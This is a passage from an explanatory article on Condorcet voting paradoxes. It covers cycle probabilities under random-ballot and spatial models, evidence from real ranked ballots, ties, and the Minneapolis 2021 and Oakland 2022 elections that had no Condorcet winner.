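The chance rises slowly as the electorate grows. Harrison-Trainor (2020), in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters*, lists exact values for odd numbers of voters, which rule out ties. They work out at 6.9% with five voters, 8.0% with 11 and 8.2% with 15. The limit, which Guilbaud first calculated in 1952, follows from the way the three margins depend on one another:

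1. Score each ballot +1 if it ranks A above B, and −1 if it ranks B above A. The total is A's margin over B. Do the same for B over C and for C over A. The majorities form a cycle if all three totals are positive or all three are negative.
2. Only the rankings ABC and CBA give the same score for "A over B" as for "B over C". The other four give opposite scores. The correlation between the two is therefore (2 − 4)/6 = −1/3, and the other two pairs of scores have the same correlation.
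3. With many voters, the central limit theorem applies. Divided by the square root of the number of voters, the three margins behave like normal (bell-shaped) variables with an average of zero and correlations of −1/3.
4. Two such variables with correlation *ρ* are both positive with probability *q* = 1/4 + arcsin(*ρ*)/2π. For *ρ* = −1/3, this is 19.6%.
5. Let *p* be the probability that all three margins are positive. By symmetry, it is also the probability that all three are negative. Each margin is positive half the time, so counting the overlaps gives *p* = 1 − 3/2 + 3*q* − *p*, or 2*p* = 3*q* − 1/2.
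6. A cycle can run in either direction, so its probability is 2*p* = 1/4 − (3/2π) arcsin(1/3), or about 8.77%.

If the three margins between three candidates were independent, random ballots would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight combinations of winners are circular. The actual figure is much lower because no ballot can support all three majorities in a cycle. Harrison-Trainor extends this to any number of candidates: among sets of margins of the same overall size, random ballots are less likely to produce the more circular ones.

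### More candidates

The chance of having no Condorcet winner rises quickly with the number of candidates. The figures for 25 voters in this table come from a simulation, and those for very large electorates follow from Harrison-Trainor's table:

| Candidates | 25 voters | Very large electorate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.4% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| 5 | 24.2% | 25.1% |
| 7 | 35.7% | 36.9% |
| 10 | 47.5% | 48.9% |

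To see why, suppose that each voter gives every candidate a random score between 0 and 1 and ranks the candidates by score. Once A's scores are fixed, A has the same probability *W* of beating each rival. The rivals' scores are independent, so A beats all *m* − 1 of them with probability *W*ᵐ⁻¹. Adding a candidate multiplies this probability by *W* again, and likewise for each existing rival, but it also adds one more potential Condorcet winner.

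The first effect always outweighs the second if the number of voters is odd and at least three. Kim and Shin proved this in *Kelly's conjectures on Condorcet winner probabilities for odd electorates* (October 2026). They also proved that, with three or more candidates, adding two voters to an odd number of voters always lowers the chance of a Condorcet winner. Both had been open conjectures since 1974, although calculated values had long supported them.

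With a fixed odd number of voters (three or more), the chance of a Condorcet winner falls towards zero as the number of candidates grows. Robert May proved this in 1971, and Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, found how fast it falls. For three voters, the chance is close to 2.78 divided by the square root of the number of candidates, or about 28% with 100 candidates and 3% with 10,000. The chance falls faster with more voters.

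Pittel (2025), in *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner*, proved that the chance of a head-to-head winner still tends to zero when the electorate grows along with the field, provided the number of voters grows much faster than the fourth power of the number of candidates.

These figures cover only top cycles, and cycles anywhere in the ranking are more common. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, with three or more random voters, the chance of avoiding every cycle shrinks exponentially as candidates are added. The proof divides the candidates into small separate groups, each with its own chance of a cycle. Thirty candidates, for example, make ten groups of three. In a large electorate, each group avoids a cycle with probability 0.9123, so all ten do with probability 0.9123 to the tenth power, or 40%. At least 60% of such elections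 therefore contain a cycle, and the true share is higher because cycles can also form among the thousands of other possible trios.

### Other ways to draw ballots at random

*Impartial anonymous culture* ignores who casts which ballot and treats every possible division of the voters among the rankings as equally likely. With 60 voters and three candidates, all 60 choosing ABC is as likely as each of the six rankings getting exactly ten voters. Under impartial culture, near-even splits are far more common than lopsided ones because there are many more ways to assign voters to them.

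Impartial anonymous culture therefore produces more lopsided electorates and fewer cycles, which occur in 6.25% of electorates with three candidates and many voters. This figure follows from Miller's method of cancelling opposite rankings. Cancelling leaves one ranking from each of the three opposite pairs, with either equally likely, so the remaining rankings form a circular set in two of the eight possible cases. A cycle also requires each remaining ranking to have less than half of the remaining ballots. The three rankings divide those ballots as two random cuts divide a stick, and the chance that no piece is longer than half the stick is 1/4. The chance of a cycle is therefore 1/4 times 1/4, which is 1/16, or 6.25%.

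A third model, the *maximal culture condition*, draws the number of voters with each ranking separately, with every number from zero up to some maximum equally likely. The size of the electorate therefore varies. Cycles occur 9.17% of the time under this model, slightly more often than under impartial culture.

All three models treat the candidates symmetrically, so before the draw no candidate is more popular than any other. William Gehrlein, who wrote the standard book on the Condorcet paradox, stressed that researchers who used such models had never claimed that the models describe any particular real situation.

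### Chance and real differences in opinion

In most elections, some candidates are more popular than others, and this matters more as the electorate grows. Suppose that each voter independently has a 51% chance of preferring A to B. A's expected margin is then 2% of the electorate. The actual margin varies around this by chance, typically by about the square root of the number of voters:

| Voters | A's expected margin | Typical variation | Chance that B beats A |
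|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 2 | 10 | 42% |
| 10,001 | 200 | 100 | 2% |
| 1,000,001 | 20,000 | 1,000 | Practically zero |

Impartial culture sets the expected margin between every pair of candidates to zero, so chance decides every comparison no matter how many people vote. A million voters would typically split by about 1,000 votes, or 0.1%. If each voter instead had a 51% chance of preferring one candidate to another, that would barely matter among 101 voters but would practically decide the result among a million. The 8.77% figure therefore describes an electorate with no tendency to prefer any candidate to any other, and even a small tendency makes it irrelevant to a large election.

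The outcome depends instead on the direction of the tilts. If voters lean towards A over B, B over C, and A over C, a large electorate will almost certainly produce those three majorities, making A the Condorcet winner. But the tilts can also form a cycle. Suppose a voter has an 18% chance of choosing each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, and the other three rankings share the remaining 46% equally. The voter then prefers A to B with probability 51.3%, and likewise B to C and C to A. With 10,000 voters, the expected margin in each comparison is 267 votes, and a cycle appears about 99% of the time.

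In *Condorcet cycles*, Kok, Shentrup and Smith give an example of how such a cycle might arise. Some voters care most about war and rank the candidates ABC, others care most about corruption and rank them BCA, and a third group cares most about religion and ranks them CAB. If each group is less than half of the electorate, the result is a cycle, and higher turnout doesn't remove it.

In the *Mallows model*, where there is a clear favourite, chance cycles quickly become rare as the electorate grows. The model starts from one central ranking, and other rankings become less likely the more swaps of neighbouring candidates it takes to reach them. Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025), in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*, proved that the chance that the central ranking's top candidate is not the Condorcet winner shrinks exponentially as voters are added. If each swap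 halves a ranking's probability, their formula for three candidates gives a chance of about 0.03% with 101 voters. Cycles are rarer still, because in some of these cases another candidate beats everyone.

Sauermann examined the opposite extreme, in which voters choose only among the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, each with equal probability. A cycle then occurs unless one ranking has a majority of the votes, so the chance of a cycle is 22% with three voters and about 99.9% with 101. Sauermann proved that no other way of drawing independent ballots makes a Condorcet winner less likely. This disproved Gehrlein's claim that the paradox is most likely when preferences are balanced between every pair of candidates.

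However, Tsetlin and colleagues, whose work Sauermann summarises, showed that impartial culture minimizes the chance of a Condorcet winner among three candidates if the underlying majority preferences do not form a cycle. So 8.77% is a reasonable ceiling for large electorates only if we have already ruled out such a cycle, which would persist however many people voted.

Real voters are not independent, since they see the same campaigns and read the same news. Caizergues and colleagues point out that if voters are interchangeable, we can still model them as voting independently once shared influences have set the tilts. Impartial anonymous culture also works this way, since it is equivalent to drawing the popularity of the six rankings at random and then letting each voter choose independently. In a large electorate, its 6.25% is the chance that the first draw produces circular tilts. The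 frequency of cycles in large elections therefore depends mainly on how often public opinion is circular, which calculations with random ballots cannot establish.

### Testing the models against real ballots

Tideman and Plassmann (2012), in *Modeling the Outcomes of Vote-Casting in Actual Elections*, compared 12 models with two collections of rankings. The first consisted of 883 three-candidate contests extracted from 84 ranked-ballot elections. The ballots came from the Electoral Reform Society, a British organisation that counted votes for other bodies. The second collection came from the American National Election Studies of 1970 to 2004, which asked people to rate politicians on a "feeling thermometer". Each respondent's ratings imply a ranking.

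A *spatial model* fitted both collections far better than any of the others. It represents voters and candidates as points in a space whose directions stand for issues or personal qualities, and voters prefer the candidates closest to them. Black's left-right line is the simplest case. With two or more dimensions, cycles are possible, but Tideman and Plassmann found that they become very rare as the electorate grows:

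| Voters | Cycles in the fitted spatial model |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.06% |

They define a cycle as an outcome in which no candidate beats all the others. Taken literally, this definition includes some exact ties, which could account for part of the 5% cycle rate with 100 voters.

The rate of cycles falls about tenfold for every tenfold increase in the number of voters. A spatial model produces this pattern if voters are spread evenly in all directions around a centre. The candidate nearer the centre then has the underlying majority in each comparison, so these majorities cannot form a cycle. Chance can create one only if all three candidates are almost equally far from the centre. If only two are, chance may reverse their order, but the third still beats both or loses to both. A cycle therefore requires two small differences in distance. The largest difference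 that chance is likely to reverse is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters, so the probability that both are small enough is inversely proportional to the number of voters.

The observed rates were close to the model's. Cycles occurred in 0.7% of the 883 contests (about six) and in 0.4% of the contests from the survey data, while the expected rate under impartial culture would be nearly 9% in both cases. The 883 contests had between 350 and 1,957 voters, and the surveys had between 759 and 2,521 respondents.

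Many of the 883 contests share the same voters, so they provide less information than 883 separate elections would. A cycle among three candidates taken from a longer ballot might not include the leading candidates. The voters were mostly members of organisations, who may disagree about fewer issues than a national electorate does.

Other spatial simulations also produce few cycles, even with more candidates. In one set with 201 voters and five candidates, the rate was never above 2% in two or four dimensions. Under impartial culture, the rate would be about 25%.

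*How frequently do different voting rules encounter voting paradoxes in three-candidate elections?* (Plassmann and Tideman, 2014) used the fitted spatial model to estimate how often 14 voting rules run into ties and nine kinds of paradox. Two Condorcet methods, the Black and Nanson rules, encountered most of these problems less often than the other rules, especially in small electorates. The Black rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise the Borda winner. The Nanson rule repeatedly eliminates candidates with below-average Borda scores.

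### Do cycles vanish completely?

Tideman had earlier fitted a different model to similar data, 87 elections that included 78 from the electoral reform societies of Britain and Ireland. Kok and colleagues give its estimates for an unlimited number of voters:

| Candidates | No Condorcet winner, Tideman's earlier model | No Condorcet winner, impartial culture |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 25.1% |
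| 10 | 5.6% | 48.9% |
| 20 | 13.2% | 68% |

Both of Tideman's models imply that random ballots greatly exaggerate how often elections have no head-to-head winner, but the models disagree about very large electorates. With three candidates, the rate levels off at about 1% in the earlier model and falls towards zero in the later one. The ballots behind the models come from electorates of one or two thousand, which are too small to show which model is right. A rate of 0.7% at that size could come from chance cycles that would disappear with more voters, or from circular opinions that would remain.

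Cycles are also rare in larger public elections, which provide better evidence. *BallotRank* (2026) reports a Condorcet winner in all but two of 538 American ranked-choice elections.

Kok and colleagues, who favour a system in which voters score candidates rather than rank them, object to extrapolating from ballots like these because almost none came from elections that used a Condorcet method. Under such a method, they argue, there might be more serious candidates and more issues, and some voters might deliberately try to create a cycle. This is a fair objection to using the fitted rates as predictions for a reformed system. But it doesn't justify returning to the 8.77% figure, which depends on a perfect balance that there is no particular reason to expect from strategic voting.

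### Incomplete ballots

Most of these models assume that voters rank every candidate, but in American elections many people rank only one. This can create a cycle even when opinion fits a left-right line. Suppose that B stands between A and C, and 100 people vote:

| Voters | Full preference | Ballot cast |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | A, B, C | A only |
| 28 | B, C, A | B, C, A |
| 27 | C, B, A | C only |

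On the voters' full preferences, B beats A by 55 to 45 and C by 73 to 27. On the ballots cast, A beats B by 45 to 28, B beats C by 28 to 27, and C beats A by 55 to 45. All supporters of A and C regard B as an acceptable compromise, but their ballots don't record this. Black's theorem doesn't apply to the ballots, because it assumes that voters express their full preferences.

Simulations suggest that this effect rarely leaves an election without a Condorcet winner. In *Candidate Moderation Under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026) simulated an electorate of 100,001 voters for each American state and the District of Columbia, based on the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey that asks people to place themselves on a scale from very liberal to very conservative. They then picked three or four voters at random to be the candidates.

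Six versions of the simulation varied how people vote. In the simplest, everyone ranks all the candidates in order of distance. In two others, about a third of voters typically rank only one candidate, in one version because the rest are too far away and in the other at random. A fourth version has people abstain if no candidate is close to them, and a fifth adds errors in how they perceive the candidates' positions. The sixth combines abstention, errors and voters leaving distant candidates unranked. The six versions produced more than 120 million elections, and more than 99% had a Condorcet winner.

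This is a useful check because the errors were large, changing about 35% of ballots with three candidates and 55% with four. But every version places people on a single line, where complete and accurate ballots would guarantee a Condorcet winner, barring ties. The simulations therefore provide little evidence about electorates that divide over several issues. The 99% figure also combines all six versions, so the rate in any one could be somewhat lower.

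McCune and colleagues mainly asked whether Condorcet methods elect more moderate candidates than instant-runoff voting does. They did when voters ranked every candidate, but most of the difference disappeared when voters left distant candidates unranked. As in the 100-voter example, incomplete ballots can hide some of a centrist's support. In practice, these missing rankings may matter more often than the occasional cycle does.

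### The chance of an exact tie

Suppose that an even number of voters, *n*, each have a 50% chance of preferring A to B. The chance of a tie is the number of ways to choose half of the voters, divided by 2ⁿ. For large *n*, this is very close to √(2/(π*n*)):

| Voters | Chance of an exact tie between two candidates |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24.6% |
| 100 | 8.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08% |

In small electorates with an even number of voters, ties can be more common than cycles. Caizergues and colleagues derive a correction to the impartial-culture figures for even electorates. With three candidates and *n* voters, it lowers the chance of a Condorcet winner by about 1.2/√*n*, or 12 percentage points with 100 voters. About 21% of elections with 100 random ballots therefore have no Condorcet winner, compared with less than 9% with 101. Most of the 100-ballot elections without a winner have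 an exact tie and no cycle. Counting every election without a Condorcet winner as a cycle would greatly overstate how common cycles are in committees and clubs.

The formula √(2/(π*n*)) is best treated as an upper estimate of the chance of a tie in a real two-candidate contest, because it assumes that opinion is perfectly balanced. With 10,000 voters, it gives a 0.8% chance of a tie. If each voter instead has a 51% chance of preferring A, the probability falls to 0.11%, and at 52% it is less than one in 300,000.

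Nobody knows the exact level of support before an election. If A's true share is equally likely to be anywhere from 40% to 60%, the chance of a tie among 10,000 voters is about 0.05%, a sixteenth of the figure for perfect balance. It also falls faster as the electorate grows, because it is inversely proportional to the number of voters rather than to the square root of that number. If turnout is equally likely to be odd or even, all of these figures halve, because complete ballots cannot produce a tie when the number of voters is odd.

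But two things make ties more likely. More candidates form more pairs that could tie (three candidates form three pairs, and ten form 45), although a tie between two losing candidates doesn't affect who wins. And if many voters leave both candidates in a pair unranked, the chance of a tie depends on the size of the smaller group that expressed a preference between them.

Ties between the strengths of two majorities matter less, because they can change the Ranked Pairs winner only if there is also a top cycle.

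## Minneapolis 2021 and Oakland 2022: two real cycles

Only two of the 538 American elections in the *BallotRank* collection have no Condorcet winner: a 2021 race for the Minneapolis city council and a 2022 race for the Oakland school board. Both cities used instant-runoff voting, not Ranked Pairs, but the ballot records are public, so anyone can run Ranked Pairs on the same votes. The Ranked Pairs winner depends on how we measure the strength of a majority in Minneapolis, but not in Oakland.

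### Minneapolis: two versions, two winners

Five candidates ran in Ward 2 of Minneapolis in November 2021. The leading three were Cam Gordon, the Green Party incumbent; Yusra Arab, whom Sahan Journal (2021) described as a centrist; and Robin Wonsley Worlobah, a democratic socialist. The other two, Tom Anderson and Guy Gaskin, lost to each of these three by more than 2,000 votes, so the Smith set is Arab, Gordon and Worlobah. McCune and McCune (2021), in *The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election*, sorted the ballots by the order in which they ranked the three:

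| Highest-ranked of the three | Ballots | Arab next | Gordon next | Worlobah next | Neither ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab | 3,236 | | 908 | 756 | 1,572 |
| Gordon | 2,800 | 801 | | 1,177 | 822 |
| Worlobah | 2,879 | 1,088 | 1,299 | | 492 |

Each head-to-head count starts with the ballots that rank either candidate highest of the three, then adds the next choices of the third candidate's supporters. Arab starts 357 votes ahead of Worlobah, but Gordon's supporters prefer Worlobah by 376, so Worlobah wins by 19. Worlobah starts 79 ahead of Gordon, but Arab's supporters prefer Gordon by 152, so Gordon wins by 73. Arab starts 436 ahead of Gordon, and Worlobah's supporters prefer Gordon by only 211, so Arab wins by 225.

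No left-right order of the three candidates fits these ballots. Each candidate comes last on more than 1,700 of the 6,029 ballots that rank at least two of them.

Here is the Ranked Pairs count with each measure of strength:

| Majority | Votes | Margin | No preference | Count by margins | Count by winning votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab over Gordon | 4,324 to 4,099 | 225 | 1,104 | Lock | Lock |
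| Gordon over Worlobah | 3,708 to 3,635 | 73 | 2,184 | Lock | Skip |
| Worlobah over Arab | 4,056 to 4,037 | 19 | 1,434 | Skip | Lock |

By margins, the order is Arab, Gordon, Worlobah. By winning votes, it is Worlobah, Arab, Gordon, so Worlobah moves from third place to first. Worlobah also won the actual instant-runoff count. (McCune and McCune's text gives Gordon 4,098 votes against Arab, but their own table adds up to 4,099, as does the tabulation in Electorama's *2021-Ward-2-Cast-Vote-Record* (2021). The difference does not affect either result.)

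The two versions disagree because many voters expressed no preference between Gordon and Worlobah. Of the 9,527 ballots, 612 rank none of the leading three, and another 1,572 rank only Arab among them. That leaves 7,343 ballots with a preference between Gordon and Worlobah, while 8,093 have a preference between Worlobah and Arab.

A majority's winning votes are half the sum of its margin and the number of ballots that rank one of the two candidates above the other. Gordon's margin over Worlobah is 54 larger than Worlobah's margin over Arab, which adds 27 winning votes. But 750 fewer ballots rank one above the other in Gordon's matchup with Worlobah, which subtracts 375. Gordon's majority therefore has 348 fewer winning votes, despite its larger margin.

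Arab's own supporters cast all 1,572 of the ballots that cause this. Suppose 698 of them had also ranked Gordon or Worlobah, split evenly between the two. Gordon would then beat Worlobah by 4,057 to 3,984. The margin would still be 73, but Gordon's majority would have one more winning vote than Worlobah's majority over Arab. The winning-votes version would therefore lock Gordon's majority, and Arab would win under both versions.

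This is an awkward result for winning votes. Arab's supporters could have helped Arab by splitting evenly between two candidates they might not have cared about, even though an even split is no evidence of which of the two is better. Margins avoid this problem because evenly divided preferences cancel out. But electing Arab overrules 4,056 people and electing Worlobah overrules only 3,708, so Worlobah is still the better choice by Schulze's argument for winning votes.

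Readers can easily overlook whether a published result measures majorities by margins or by winning votes. *BallotRank* lists Worlobah as the winner under Minimax, Ranked Pairs and Schulze. But in its table of margins, Arab loses by 15, Worlobah by 73 and Gordon by 225, so all three methods would elect Arab if they used margins. The listed winner is consistent with using winning votes. A law that prescribed Ranked Pairs without defining the strength of a majority would have given both Arab and Worlobah grounds to claim the seat.

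### Oakland: one winner under both versions

Oakland's District 4 elected a school director in November 2022. The three official candidates were Mike Hutchinson, Pecolia Manigo and Nick Resnick. McCune (2023), in *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election*, gives the complete ballots, which reduce to this table if we leave out write-in candidates:

| First choice | Ballots | Hutchinson next | Manigo next | Resnick next | Neither ranked |
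|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hutchinson | 8,227 | | 3,563 | 2,337 | 2,327 |
| Manigo | 8,190 | 4,194 | | 2,150 | 1,846 |
| Resnick | 10,015 | 3,095 | 3,180 | | 3,740 |

Resnick had about 1,800 more first choices than either rival. Manigo's supporters preferred Hutchinson to Resnick by 2,044, which was enough to overturn that lead. Hutchinson's supporters preferred Manigo to Resnick by only 1,226, which was not. Between Hutchinson and Manigo, Hutchinson had 37 more first choices, but Resnick's supporters preferred Manigo by 85. The three results form a cycle:

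| Majority | Votes | Margin | Count by margins | Count by winning votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resnick over Manigo | 12,352 to 11,753 | 599 | Lock | Lock |
| Hutchinson over Resnick | 12,421 to 12,165 | 256 | Lock | Lock |
| Manigo over Hutchinson | 11,370 to 11,322 | 48 | Skip | Skip |

The two measures order the first two majorities differently, but Manigo's majority over Hutchinson is the weakest by both. Both versions of Ranked Pairs therefore rank the candidates Hutchinson, Resnick, Manigo. As in Minneapolis, one candidate's supporters left many preferences blank, with 3,740 people ranking only Resnick. But the preferences they left out are between Manigo and Hutchinson, the pair that already had the smallest margin, so the blanks only widen the gap between that majority and the other two.

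Hutchinson was also the correct winner under instant-runoff voting, although Resnick took the seat first. Manigo had the fewest first choices, and after she was eliminated, Hutchinson beat Resnick by 256 votes.

### How a software setting changed the winner

In a cycle of three, an instant runoff elects a different candidate depending on whom it eliminates first. In Oakland, Hutchinson beats Resnick if Manigo is eliminated, Resnick beats Manigo if Hutchinson is eliminated, and Manigo beats Hutchinson if Resnick is eliminated. The result therefore depended on whether Hutchinson or Manigo finished last, and only 37 votes separated them.

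Under Oakland's rules, if a voter leaves the first ranking blank, the next choice moves up immediately. But Alameda County's counting software had the wrong setting for the 2022 election. The county Registrar of Voters' *Ranked-Choice Voting Tally* explains that the software instead suspended 235 ballots in this race. According to McCune, these included ballots with a write-in candidate in first place. The suspended ballots returned to the count only after the first of the three official candidates was eliminated.

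FairVote, an organisation that promotes ranked choice voting, describes the effect on Election Law Blog. In the original first-round tally, Hutchinson trailed Manigo by 29 votes, so the software eliminated him, and Resnick then defeated Manigo. The correct setting gives Hutchinson 80 more first-round votes and Manigo 14 more, which puts Hutchinson 37 votes ahead of Manigo.

FairVote and the California Ranked Choice Voting Coalition found the error while checking the ballot records. The registrar acknowledged it on 28 December 2022, after the county had certified Resnick's victory. Ballotpedia's *Mike Hutchinson (California)* gives the later events:

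- On 29 December, Hutchinson asked a court to overturn the certified result.
- On 9 January 2023, Resnick took the oath of office. His lawyer argued that the registrar had no authority to recount the votes after certification.
- On 21 February, Resnick resigned, saying that a long legal fight would not serve the community.
- On 6 March, Judge Brad Seligman declared Hutchinson the winner.
- On 22 March, Hutchinson took the District 4 seat.

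The judge had planned a trial for March, according to Local News Matters' *Ranked choice wrangling trial to determine winner of Oakland school board election* (2023), but Resnick's resignation made a long dispute unnecessary. Hutchinson already represented District 5, so his move left that seat vacant. Only 3,590 of the district's 25,483 registered voters (14%) voted in the special election that November, according to Alameda County's *District Canvass* (2023).

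The registrar found no other race in which the setting had changed the outcome. The error would not have changed the result of most elections, because it only delayed some ballots by a round. It mattered in Oakland because two candidates were almost tied for last place and, because of the cycle, the winner depended on which of them was eliminated. Such a delay would not affect Ranked Pairs, which compares every pair of candidates on all the ballots and has no eliminations. Software that dropped ballots or misread their rankings could still change a Ranked Pairs result.

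The order of eliminations mattered just as much in Minneapolis. McCune and McCune divide Ward 2 into two groups, precincts 1 and 5 and the other nine precincts. In precincts 1 and 5, an instant runoff among the leading three candidates would eliminate Worlobah, and Arab would beat Gordon. In the other nine, it would eliminate Gordon, and Arab would beat Worlobah by 12 votes. Arab would therefore win in each group, but he loses the ward as a whole because the combined count eliminates Gordon first, and Worlobah's 31-vote lead over Arab in precincts 1 and 5 is larger than Arab's lead in the other nine.

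Arab could have won by losing first-choice votes. If 80 voters who ranked Arab first, Gordon second and Worlobah third had swapped their first two choices, Gordon would have finished one vote ahead of Worlobah. The count would then have eliminated Worlobah, and Arab would have beaten Gordon by 4,244 to 4,179. Ranked Pairs is monotone, so ranking a candidate lower on some ballots cannot make that candidate win.

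### How many voters could have ended the cycles?

A voter who reverses two neighbouring candidates on their ballot changes the margin between them by two. Reversing any one of the three majorities ends the cycle, and the candidate who had lost that comparison becomes the Condorcet winner:

| Majority to reverse | Margin | Voters needed | New Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worlobah over Arab | 19 | 10 | Arab |
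| Gordon over Worlobah | 73 | 37 | Worlobah |
| Arab over Gordon | 225 | 113 | Gordon |
| Manigo over Hutchinson | 48 | 25 | Hutchinson |
| Hutchinson over Resnick | 256 | 129 | Resnick |
| Resnick over Manigo | 599 | 300 | Manigo |

About one voter in a thousand could have ended either cycle: 10 of 9,527 in Minneapolis or 25 of 26,432 in Oakland.

In Minneapolis, the final certified result was even closer. Arab requested a recount, the city's first full recount of a ranked-choice race, according to Star Tribune's *Robin Wonsley Worlobah once again declared winner after recount* (2021). Officials examined all 9,799 ballots by hand, including those that ranked nobody in this race. Worlobah's lead over Arab fell from 19 votes to 13, at 4,055 to 4,042, according to City of Minneapolis' *2021 City Council Ward 2 election results* (2021). On those totals, seven voters could have made Arab the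 Condorcet winner by switching their preference from Worlobah to Arab. The recount covered only the final round between Worlobah and Arab, so there is no hand count of the other two comparisons.

The rules for reading unclear ballots can also matter at this scale. In Oakland, McCune counted 225 ballots that gave two candidates the same ranking and 304 that skipped a ranking and then used a later one. Alameda County ignores a double ranking and everything after it, while Minneapolis skips only the double ranking and continues with the next choice. McCune found that Hutchinson wins the instant runoff under the rules of every American elections office he checked. Other tabulations give slightly different totals. Electorama's *School Director Dist. 4* (2022) has Hutchinson beating Resnick by 248 votes, and *BallotRank* has margins of 557, 299 and 46 for the three majorities. The *BallotRank*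 majorities still form a cycle, and Hutchinson still wins under Ranked Pairs.

Elsewhere, these rules might have changed the winner. In a 2021 council race in Portland, Maine, the software count ended in a tie, with 8,529 votes each for the last two candidates, Brandon Mazer and Roberto Rodriguez. Rodriguez won after a hand recount. McCune calculates that Mazer would have led the software count by 13 votes if Portland had read double rankings as Minneapolis does.

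It is hard to infer much about public opinion from such small margins. If 8,093 voters each chose between Worlobah and Arab by tossing a coin, the margin would typically be around 90 votes, far more than the actual 19. Chance could also easily produce Gordon's margin of 73 over Worlobah. In Oakland, the typical coin-toss margin between Manigo and Hutchinson would be about 150 votes, three times the actual margin.

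Small chance differences in who turned out could have produced these cycles, so they are weak evidence that either electorate had lasting circular preferences. A larger electorate with the same underlying opinions might well have had a Condorcet winner.

### Three rankings for five candidates

Minneapolis let voters rank only three of the five candidates. Someone who ranked two of the leading three could still express a preference between every pair of them, because a ranked candidate counts as preferred to an unranked one. But someone who ranked Gordon, Anderson and Gaskin could not express a preference between Worlobah and Arab.

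Electorama's ballot list contains at least 101 ballots of this kind, more than five times Worlobah's original 19-vote margin over Arab. If all 101 voters had been able to rank a fourth candidate, and 61 had preferred Arab to Worlobah, Arab would have beaten Worlobah by two votes and become the Condorcet winner. At least 84 other voters used their three rankings on Arab, Anderson and Gaskin, so they could not show a preference between Gordon and Worlobah. Gordon's lead over Worlobah is safer, since 79 of those 84 would have had to prefer Worlobah to reverse it.

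We don't know how these voters would have used a fourth ranking. Gordon's supporters preferred Worlobah to Arab by 1,177 to 801, which suggests that the cycle might have remained. But those who also ranked Anderson and Gaskin may have been unusual among Gordon's supporters. City of Minneapolis' *2021 Council Ward 2 Round Results Summary* (2021) shows that after Anderson, Gaskin and the write-in candidates were eliminated, 517 ballots passed to Arab, 292 to Gordon and 116 to Worlobah. If the 101 voters had similar views, their missing preferences would have ended the cycle.

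Oakland's voters could rank all three official candidates and two write-ins. McCune therefore considers its cycle "cleaner" and calls the election the first documented one without a Condorcet winner in which voters could provide a complete ranking. The cycle reflects what voters chose to put on their ballots, but it may not reflect their full preferences, because some ranked only one candidate. Had all 3,740 people who ranked only Resnick also chosen between Manigo and Hutchinson, a split of 1,895 to 1,845 in Hutchinson's favour would have made him the Condorcet winner. Unlike some voters in Minneapolis, these voters had room on their ballots to express that preference.

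### Who could object to the winner?

In both elections, a majority of those with a preference would have favoured a particular rival over the winner, whoever won:

| Winner | Rival with majority support | Rival's margin |
|---|---|---|
| Arab | Worlobah | 19 |
| Worlobah | Gordon | 73 |
| Gordon | Arab | 225 |
| Hutchinson | Manigo | 48 |
| Resnick | Hutchinson | 256 |
| Manigo | Resnick | 599 |

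Ranked Pairs by margins elects Arab in Minneapolis and Hutchinson in Oakland, because each had the narrowest head-to-head loss in the cycle. This gives the winner an answer to the strongest complaint. If Manigo's supporters argue that more people preferred her to Hutchinson, he can reply that Resnick beat her by a much larger majority, and that he beat Resnick. But Manigo's supporters are still right that more people preferred her to him, and a completion rule only decides which majority to set aside.

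Other arguments favour other candidates. Worlobah in Minneapolis and Resnick in Oakland had the most first choices. Resnick also had the best combined record in Oakland. He won one matchup by 599 votes and lost the other by 256, for a total of +343, compared with +208 for Hutchinson and −551 for Manigo. The candidate with the highest total wins under a version of the Borda count that divides the unused points equally among unranked candidates. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (Fox and Bruyns, 2025) tested five versions of the method. All five elect Arab in Minneapolis. In Oakland, four elect Resnick and one elects Hutchinson.

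McCune nevertheless thinks Hutchinson is the best choice, partly because his defeat was the narrowest and he had the most first and second choices combined. Hutchinson also wins under both versions of Borda that McCune tried if write-in candidates are included, but one version elects Resnick if they are not. McCune concludes that in such a close election it is almost as if we were "choosing a voting method instead of choosing a winning candidate", and that there may be no meaningful sense in which one candidate is the most deserving.

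That seems right for Minneapolis, where the Ranked Pairs winner depends on how the rule treats blank rankings, and people can reasonably disagree about that. The case for Hutchinson is stronger, since he wins under both versions of Ranked Pairs and under the actual election rule. In either city, a completion rule is easier to defend if the law specifies it before anyone knows whom it will help. In Minneapolis, choosing between margins and winning votes after the count would have meant choosing between Arab and Worlobah.

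Another objection is that Hutchinson's victory in Oakland depended on a losing candidate being in the race. If Resnick had not run and voters' other preferences had stayed the same, Manigo would have beaten Hutchinson. No completion rule could have prevented this objection, because it applies to every possible winner. If Resnick wins, removing Manigo makes Hutchinson the winner, and if Manigo wins, removing Hutchinson makes Resnick the winner.

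The same argument works for any cycle of three. Whoever wins, one of the other two candidates has a majority over them, and any rule that respects majorities between two candidates would have to elect that candidate if the third had not run. In Minneapolis, Arab would win if majorities were measured by margin, but only because Gordon ran. Worlobah would win if they were measured by winning votes, but only because Arab ran. None of these losing candidates is a spoiler in Holliday and Pacuit's narrower sense, because each has a majority over the candidate who would win without them, as Resnick did over Manigo in Oakland.

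The only way to avoid this is to use a rule that sometimes elects the less popular of two candidates. Fox and Bruyns give an example from San Leandro, California, where Victor Aguilar beat Lee Thomas in a two-candidate race in 2018 by 11,902 votes to 11,358. Thomas would have won by 30,286 points to 30,226 under a version of the Borda count that gives two points for a first choice, one for a second choice and none to an unranked candidate. This is because more of Aguilar's supporters ranked Thomas second than Thomas's supporters ranked Aguilar second.

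## Thousands of counted ranked-ballot elections

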